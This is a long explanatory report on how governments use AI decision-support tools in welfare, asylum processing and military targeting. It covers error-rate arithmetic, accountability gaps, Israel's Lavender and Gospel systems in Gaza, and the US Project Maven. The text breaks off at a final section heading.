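# Government use of AI for fast decisions in war, welfare and policing: reported harms and gaps in accountability

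## How these systems make decisions, and what accountability requires

Armies, police forces, welfare agencies and immigration offices use software to pick out people, places and cases for action. The output may be a proposed bombing target, a benefit claim marked as suspicious, a name for a face on a camera or a short summary of a long interview. Most of these tools are *decision support systems*, which suggest, rank or summarise options for a person who formally decides. Saving money is a large part of their appeal. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that American federal and state agencies short of resources have turned to automation since the turn of the millennium, notably to contain costs. More recently, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) describes understaffed state agencies that experiment with AI in benefits administration. One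 agency claimed that its system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules.

"Real-time" is a loose term for these decisions. They can take seconds, as when an alarm sends out a patrol car, or days, as when an agency stops a payment before anyone has looked into the case. The important feature is that the agency acts first and makes a full check later, if at all.

### From record to repair

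In an invented but ordinary case, an agency checks a woman who receives housing benefit. It starts with records of her declared income, her address and the people she lives with. (A police force or an army may start with sensor data instead, such as camera images or sound recordings.) Software then turns the records into a score or a match. A *risk score* is a number or level that estimates how likely something is to be true of a person or case, here that the woman's claim is fraudulent. In a *data match*, the agency compares two databases and treats a difference or an overlap between them as a sign of error, fraud or identity. For example, the woman's declared income may differ from the tax office's figure.

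The system then compares her score with a *threshold*, the score above which the agency picks a case out for action. Someone has to choose this threshold, often taking into account how many cases the staff can handle. Her score is above it, so the system produces a *flag*, although nobody has found any fraud at this point.

A caseworker reviews the flag. Officials call this arrangement a *human in the loop* because a person must approve the output before it takes effect. How useful the review is depends on whether the caseworker has enough time and can see the underlying records. It also depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook problems the machine fails to flag. If the caseworker approves, the agency stops the payment and sends the woman a notice. She appeals. If she wins, the agency has to pay the arrears. It also has to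 correct the record, or the same mismatch will flag her again next month, and it may owe her compensation for the rent she could not pay.

The law can require a hearing before a decision takes effect. *Dialogic Due Process* (Parkin, 2019) notes that in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court required an evidentiary hearing before the government ends certain benefits. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, a 1988 US statute on computer matching bars agencies from cutting anyone off because of a match until they have verified it and let the person respond. The piece also argues that agencies now follow these rules in form only, with notices that give a code as the reason and appeals that come after the harm. Legislators could not require a hearing before an air strike or an armed police stop, because the person learns of the decision from the action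 itself. Any safeguard against mistakes in these cases has to operate before the action.

People whom the system misses do not meet the threshold, so their cases go no further. They get no review or letter and have nothing to appeal, even if they needed the agency to act.

### Rules, matches, models and summaries

The oldest of these systems run on fixed rules written by people, such as stopping a payment if declared income exceeds a set amount. Anyone with the code can easily read such rules, but the rules can be wrong. Calo and Citron describe benefit systems that cut or ended people's benefits without explanation because programmers had embedded erroneous rules, mostly by mistake or inattention. One wrong line affects every claimant it applies to. A data match usually relies on a simple rule too. Its weak point is the inference drawn from a mismatch, since two income figures may cover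 different months and two files with the same name may belong to different people.

In machine learning, developers give a program past examples, such as old claims with a label for those that turned out to be fraudulent, and the program derives from them a model that scores new claims, without anyone writing the scoring rule. If past investigators looked mostly at one group, the labels reflect that focus, and so do the model's scores.

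The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include machine learning and expert systems that reason from knowledge encoded by specialists. They exclude software that only executes fixed human-written rules or filters a database, and even some systems that use well-established statistical methods such as logistic regression. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition covers. Many data matches would probably fall outside it. That distinction is of little use to someone who has lost her housing benefit, and *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) rejects it as a limit on accountability, holding that the duty to answer for a decision does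 not depend on whether the model is a black box or the process is fully automatic.

Language models, which are machine-learning systems that generate text, can influence a decision in a new way, without any score, threshold or flag. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum claims are not decided in real time, but this tool is unusually well documented. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, and that the quality of decisions did not appear to change. However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so these findings apply to summaries that had already been checked.

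The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaign group Open Rights Group and the university SOAS, that the summary shapes what officials see before they decide, and that nobody requires them to check it against the source. Both statements can be true, since officials can be required to read a transcript without being required to compare it with the summary. But if every official reads the whole transcript, it is not obvious how the tool saves 23 minutes. The Home Office's evaluation describes the summary as a refresher, which would explain a quicker second reading but not a quicker first one.

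The Home Office has checked few of the AI summaries since the launch. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, October 2026), which draws on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries the Home Office checked failed, or 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so the two failure rates may rest on different standards.

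### How many flags are right

For systems that do produce flags, the first thing to know is *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really have the property sought. It depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of all people who have the property; *s* the detection rate, the share of those people whom the system flags; and *f* the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then a proportion *sp* of the population gets a correct flag, a proportion *f*(1 − *p*) gets a wrong one, and

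precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose an agency screens one million people, of whom 0.1% commit fraud, and its system catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve people flagged have committed no fraud.

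A vendor could still describe this system as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 99% of the million people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%. Precision also depends heavily on which group the agency screens. In a group where 10% of people commit fraud, the same detection and error rates give a precision of 91%, so a good result from a test on known suspects is weak evidence that the system would work well on the whole population.

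Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A *false positive* is a flagged case that lacks the property, and a *false negative* is an unflagged case that has it. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for the same million people.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
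|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 400 | 38% |

Choosing the best row is a policy judgment about the consequences of errors. An agency may accept thousands of false positives if a flag leads to a polite letter, but it should not if a flag leads to an arrest. If the system is meant to find people in danger, the 400 missed cases in the last row may be the worst outcome in the table.

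The number of flags also limits how thoroughly officials can review each case. At ten minutes each, the 10,890 flags in the middle row take 1,815 hours to review, roughly a year's work for one official. At the low threshold, reviews of the same length would require nearly five officials. An agency with only one will either build up a backlog or spend two minutes on each case.

Agencies often do not know their systems' error rates. To measure precision, an agency has to investigate flagged cases without relying on the flag; if caseworkers simply confirm the flags, precision will look excellent. To estimate false negatives, it has to investigate a random sample of people whom the system did not flag, which costs money and finds few missed cases.

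### What it means to be accountable

Most writers on algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because it doesn't put anyone in front of a body that can question them. The possibility of punishment is enough, even if none follows. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at securing redress.

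He also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Software increases the number of people and companies involved. In the asylum case, OpenAI built the model, Microsoft's platform runs it, someone wrote the instructions that the Home Office will not publish, and a caseworker signs the decision. A forum can avoid the problem by holding the organisation as a whole to account, but this leaves open which individual did what.

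Bovens's definition concerns what happens to the actor, so a minister could explain, face judgement and resign while the woman in the example still had no housing benefit. Later work on algorithms includes people like her. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that blameworthy harm almost always entitles the person who suffered it to demand explanations. It makes sense to go further and count repair as part of accountability. An *accountability gap* then exists when harm occurs but no one has to explain it, face judgement for it or repair it.

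### Where accountability fails

Secrecy can prevent people from challenging a decision, and it can be lawful. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, decided that the Home Office had correctly used an exemption protecting immigration controls to withhold parts of the business rules for a tool that identifies and prioritises immigration cases. Partial openness may not help much. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that someone told her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with an outcome, complainants who got at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. However, strong cases are more likely to reach court and to win access to evidence, and Stewart does not claim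 that access caused the success.

A forum also needs records to examine. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats record-keeping as part of accountability because an actor cannot give an account without records. Some automated government systems of the early 2000s kept no audit trail, according to an article on The Living Library, so nobody could review the facts and law behind their decisions. For a fast system, the record has to include what the reviewer saw and for how long, or an investigator cannot tell whether the reviewer considered the decision or approved it by reflex.

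People also need to know when AI has played a part in a decision about them. North Carolina's August 2025 framework tells state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) points out that it disclaims any enforceable right for them. Benefit applicants there keep their ordinary appeals, but those who don't know AI was involved have little reason to raise it. British asylum seekers are in a similar position. Illingworth writes that they may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the AI summary of it, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them the summary exists.

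Involving a human in a decision can make it harder to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that EU data protection law gives people a right to contest a decision only when it rests solely on automated processing. A caseworker's genuine involvement can therefore take the case outside that right. The person affected also needs to understand how the official used the model's recommendation, not just how the model produced it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets this complication aside by assuming full automation.

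Individual appeals rarely reveal a pattern across thousands of cases. Finding one requires an outside investigator with the power to demand the agency's files. Such scrutiny of the Home Office's asylum tools has barely begun. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but will not confirm which topics are under consideration. Open Rights Group says there are no plans for an independent audit.

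Even a successful challenge can end without a remedy. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. An agency can repay a stopped benefit with interest. After a wrongful arrest, it can apologize, pay compensation and delete the entry from its files. After a death, it can compensate the family and change how it works, but it cannot undo the death.

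## Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with an air campaign against Gaza, and its army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Decision support systems helped the army find targets at this pace.

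Most public knowledge of how officers used these systems comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly published their accounts in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of what they said, and no court or official inquiry has settled the dispute.

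### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as potential targets. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF says the tool combines data from separate sources and suggests which physical objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. The army first used it in an operation in 2021. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military credited the Gospel with finding fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In an earlier +972 investigation, which Common Dreams summarised, a former officer described it more harshly, saying the army had created a "mass assassination factory".

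According to the officers, Lavender scores the residents of Gaza on how likely they are to be militants and flags those with high scores. "Where's Daddy?", one of several tracking programs, alerted a targeting officer when a flagged person entered his family home, and the officer could then mark the house for bombing.

In *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, Human Rights Watch classifies both Lavender and the Gospel as machine learning. "Where's Daddy?" may be simpler, since a fixed rule that compares a phone's location with a home address could produce its alerts, but the officers did not explain how the program worked.

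The Gospel identifies buildings by their suspected military use. Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" were used together to target a house because a suspect had come home. Several officers told Abraham that the army routinely chose to bomb suspects in family homes where no military activity was taking place, partly because its surveillance systems could link almost anyone in Gaza to a house.

### From training data to air strike

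The army changed its targeting policy before it came to rely on Lavender. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed people in their own homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each commander, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so the army turned to Lavender to find them.

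Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender. (Microsoft later restricted the unit's access to some of its services.) The unit's staff gave the program data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it identified characteristics they shared. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) notes that the officers did not say what kinds of data these were. However, the unit's commander had published a book in 2021, under a pen name, on how to build such a "target machine". His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, as well as changing phones every few months and moving house often, both of which many civilians do in a war.

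The training labels were another weakness. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such examples will tend to flag other people who communicate like officials or rescue workers.

Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. The army set the threshold score for an attack, and officers changed it. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets because superiors were shouting at them for more. At its peak, the system flagged 37,000 people. B. said the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that under broader definitions Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence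 staff.

About two weeks into the war, after a test on a sample of flagged people, the army gave general approval for officers to act on Lavender's flags. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a flag almost as an order. They did not have to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had flagged someone. For junior suspects they checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

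One officer could approve all 37,000 flags in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The quick check could detect women flagged by mistake but not male civilians, and nearly everyone on the list was male.

Officers then copied names from the list into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?". At first they entered several thousand people, including Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later they entered everyone Lavender had flagged. One source said he had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The alerts could be out of date by the time the aircraft arrived. An officer described one case in which the target came home at 8 p.m. but moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children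 were inside.

Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes on junior suspects to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each, without weighing the importance of the individual target. B. said the limit fell to five, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and then rose again. On several occasions the army permitted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. A source told +972 Magazine that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill one brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, on 17 October. For comparison, the magazine cites an American general who served in the campaign against Islamic State. He said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero.

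Software also estimated how many civilians were in a house by reducing the prewar number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled, so a house of ten people in a half-empty district counted as five. The calculation left out displaced relatives sheltering there. Even if officers strictly enforced a limit of 15 civilians, more could be killed, because the limit applied to the estimate. For strikes on junior suspects, the army dropped its usual check afterwards on who had died, so officers often did not know whether they had killed the target or how many other people they had killed.

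### What the 10% error rate measures

The best-known figure about Lavender is that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. It comes from a test done before the general approval, in which intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had flagged. Because the sample contained only flagged people, the test estimated Lavender's precision but not how many militants it missed.

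What the staff counted as an error is less clear. Abraham writes in one passage that they tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets were not members of its military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll would count as a correct target by the first test but an error by the second. If the staff used the loose definition in the training data, some of the targets they counted as correct were civilians. They presumably also relied on the army's intelligence files, in which case they would not have noticed mistakes in those files.

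If the sample's 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, 3,700 were wrongly flagged. Chance alone makes that estimate uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A bigger problem is that staff tested the list as it stood about two weeks into the war, and officers later moved the threshold. A lower threshold usually means lower precision. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the first 20,000 people were wrongly listed, as in the test, and that a lower threshold added another 17,000, of whom 30% were wrongly listed. The list would then contain 7,100 errors (19%) instead of the 3,700 implied by a 10% rate, even if the original test was sound.

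According to The Guardian, the United States and Israel estimated before the war that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, which allows a rough check on Lavender's accuracy. If 90% of the 37,000 people it flagged were correctly identified, it found 33,300 operatives, more than the highest estimate of the whole force. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also covered, could make up the difference, but only if the system found nearly every fighter in Gaza. A broader definition of "operative" is at least as likely an explanation.

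None of these figures is a count of deaths. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, and the officers disagreed about how long it targeted junior suspects. One, E., said the mass bombing of juniors stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But approval to act on Lavender's flags came about two weeks into the war, and another source said everyone on the list entered the tracking systems some weeks after that. If E. is right about the dates, Lavender's flags led to far fewer strikes than the other accounts imply.

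The error rate also leaves out mistakes in locating people. B. said a common error happened when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed whoever was carrying it. A test of whether the named person belonged to Hamas would probably have missed such errors.

Above all, the 90% accuracy figure for Lavender leaves out bystanders. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses based on flags that were 90% accurate, with every target at home and no survivors, it would kill 90 militants, 10 wrongly flagged men and 1,000 other people. If Lavender made no mistakes, the army would spare those 10 men and the 100 people in their houses. The other 900 civilians would still die, because the army chose to bomb people at home and was willing to accept that many civilian deaths.

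### The military's account

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In a longer account, it said that an analyst must examine every suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also said that each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

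The IDF also argues that the tools help it obey the law of war, under which an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, because an analyst who can see all the relevant sources at once should make fewer mistakes than one who searches them by hand. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) reports a similar defence by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that the tools belong to a very preliminary stage, after which lawyers and senior intelligence officers review the proposals and sometimes send them back. Later in the war, defence officials told the Israeli news site Ynet that reviewers had rejected hundreds of potential targets because of the risk to civilians or hostages, but did not say how many the reviewers had approved.

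B., who described his own checks as worthless, also defended the software. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, because grieving and angry people do make bad decisions about whom to kill. But a model's scores cannot correct for a commander who demands a longer list of targets, and people who were grieving and angry also chose the score threshold and the limits on civilian deaths. Two of the officers used the word "revenge" to describe the army's policy or its mood in those weeks.

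Much of the IDF's reply is compatible with the testimony, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did in the autumn of 2023. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles the two accounts by arguing that the army built the tools to help analysts, but officers under pressure began using them to validate targets. He also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make targeting more accurate. It attributes the hurried reviews the officers described to a likely mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve targets.

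The IDF says it does not use a system that predicts whether someone is a militant, but the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described one in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. In a recording that Abraham obtained, the officer, introduced as "Col. Yoav", said the system finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. The unit had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He stressed that people make the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, so the IDF could still be right about the program of that name, but it has not explained what became of the system in the lecture.

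The IDF also denies assessing civilian harm by category, as it would be doing if it set a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior suspect. According to a legal defence of Israeli practice in The Cipher Brief, the only legal test is whether the commander's judgement was reasonable, and no manual lists acceptable numbers of civilian deaths. That reasoning also counts against a fixed allowance. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes and clearly not in others, so an army cannot set one number for a whole class of targets.

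The pace of the campaign is some independent evidence of haste. Elliott calculates from the Israeli air force's own announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten lawyers were reviewing targets at a time, which would give each of them about 17 minutes per target. In a published response, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that an army fighting on this scale cannot provide one. Some of the targets may also have been on file for years. The 100 hours came before the general approval for Lavender, so the strike rate is evidence of how fast the army was working but not of how it used Lavender.

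### What anonymous witnesses can establish

Cox also warned against relying on unnamed sources, whose knowledge and motives outsiders cannot check. The warning is fair, but it applies much more to some claims than to others, partly because the number of witnesses behind each claim varies. The officers described work they had done themselves, and several admitted to acts that could expose them to prosecution. Their views of the war also differed, and some defended the use of Lavender.

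| Claim | Support in Abraham's report | Military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people | Four officers | There is no kill list |
| Reviewers checked only that a junior target was male | Several officers; one gave the figure of 20 seconds | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| The army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two officers, with different figures | Commanders assess each strike individually |
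| The army used only unguided bombs on junior targets | Three officers | Unguided bombs are standard weapons, and most munitions used were guided |

Other evidence fits parts of this account. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, as one would expect if the army was bombing homes. US intelligence estimated that about 45% of the munitions Israel dropped were unguided, which fits both the officers' account and the IDF's statement that most were guided. Neither figure shows that Lavender selected the people in those homes.

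A later investigation, reported by Middle East Eye, used an Israeli military database of fighters the army believed dead or probably dead. Comparing that list with the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted at the time implies that 17% of the dead were fighters and 83% were civilians. The military did not at first dispute the database or its numbers, but later told the Guardian that it wished to rephrase its answer. The civilian share would be lower if the database missed fighters the army could not identify. These figures cover deaths from all attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

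The testimony is therefore good evidence that an AI system scored people, that for some period the army acted on its flags with very little checking, and that there were fixed limits on civilian deaths. It cannot show how often any of this happened, because the six sources, who all spoke to the same journalist, saw only part of a large operation. Human Rights Watch also found it impossible to document when and where the army used these tools. An investigator would need the system's logs, each day's thresholds and the strike files, all of which the army holds.

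### "NAZA" and the demand for prosecutions

In September 2026 Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor presented "NAZA", a documentary, at the Venice film festival, where it won the Special Jury Prize. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. The film adds witnesses, but the directors had already used some of these interviews in their earlier reports, so the 24 soldiers are not a separate group independently confirming what the first six said.

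The film's directors go further than the 2024 article, concluding that Israel killed civilians intentionally, not as a by-product of the war on Hamas. One officer told them of hundreds of cases in which he cleared a house for bombing when he knew a family was going about its evening there, with a television on or a baby crying. His account is direct evidence that officers knew civilians would die, but weaker evidence of what the country's leaders intended, because intelligence officers carried out the policy and did not write it.

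Ben Daniel's essay of 30 November 2026, also in +972, examines intent and AI's part in it. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the army chief reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief replied that the army did not have that many approved. Ben Daniel argues that AI removed this shortage of approved targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. He writes that Israel could not have carried out what he calls a genocide on this scale without AI.

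His figures do not isolate the effect of AI. The army had also made junior members into targets, bombed them at home and accepted more civilian deaths, and each choice would have lengthened the list with any method. Experts in international law and AI warfare similarly told +972 Magazine in 2024 that human decisions were responsible for the carnage. Still, the officers said that nobody could have investigated tens of thousands of junior suspects using the old procedure. The army plausibly could not have pursued that policy so quickly without software, but that does not explain why it chose the policy.

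The Israeli government's reaction has focused on the film and its participants. Kampmark (2026) mentions in *The Language of Extermination* that a minister accused the filmmakers of treason, and quotes an IDF document that calls their picture of the targeting process "distorted, misleading and disingenuous". On 12 October, Netanyahu called on the army chief, the head of the Shin Bet and the attorney general to investigate the participants and pursue criminal charges, according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu demands investigation into participants in NAZA film* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* lists the allegations as security offences, criminal defamation and harm to Israel's diplomatic and security interests.

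Netanyahu's letter asked officials to prosecute the interviewees, which is short of an indictment, although Euronews' *Benjamin Netanyahu orders prosecution of 'NAZA' documentary interviewees* (2026) describes it as an order in its headline. On 5 December, Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on an activist site, still described him as demanding indictments, which suggests that prosecutors had not filed any. The IDF updated its account of Lavender and the Gospel a week after the letter. It repeats that the tools reduce errors but gives no error rate, and it mentions no inquiry into how officers used them in 2023.

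## Project Maven and American targeting from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, a US military targeting system, has a better-documented history than Lavender. It began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to recognise objects in drone video. Its main product today, the Maven Smart System, combines feeds from many sensors on one map, suggests and ranks targets, and proposes weapons to hit them. A commander still formally decides on each strike, so Maven is a decision support system.

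Much of this history comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the programme's budget is classified and that freedom-of-information requests have not reached it for years. He also says insiders may sometimes have given Manson a selective view.

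### From drone video to a targeting platform

American drones were filming more than people could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, wanted software to search the footage. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model using computer vision, which applies machine learning to images. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and the demonstration won over the deputy defence secretary.

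In December 2017 the team took its first models to US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where they worked badly. As Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything it could find. The operators disconnected it. Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display, including whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Opinions began to change when, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

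Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a much better figure from the Middle East, about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The two figures may be based on different footage and scoring methods.

Google worked on the early algorithms and was supposed to build the map as well, but after its employees protested in 2018, it did not renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

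The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces and passed their locations to Ukraine, calling them "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. A 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). All five commands now have it.

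*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises the Pentagon chief AI officer's description of the current version of Maven. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications in one picture of the battlefield. An officer selects a target on the screen, and the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and suggests a line of attack and a munition. Officers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Much of the improvement therefore comes from combining data, which can be done without AI.

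Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the targeting cycle had involved people at six points before Maven. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points, and people only supervised at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision.

### Claude and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Manson adds that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, while computer vision still finds the targets in images. The two kinds of model would probably make different mistakes. A vision model might label a bus as a missile launcher, and a language model might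 rank a site too highly or leave a doubt out of a summary.

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Manson's sources said Maven was one of these tools, though Cooper did not name it.

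None of this shows how many of the strikes depended on AI. Manson says that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A military can prepare target lists years before a war, and a large air force could work through them without Maven. The software probably matters more for moving targets and for drawing up a new list once aircraft have struck the targets on the old one. It is unclear whether AI had any part in the first day's strike on a school in Minab.

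The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over how it may use the company's models, but it is keeping Maven. iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Reuters saw a memo making the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which secures long-term funding. Another memo, titled "Funding Palantir", followed in August. Vincent's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) reported that defence officials would not answer many of the questions it raised.

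### What the test figures measure

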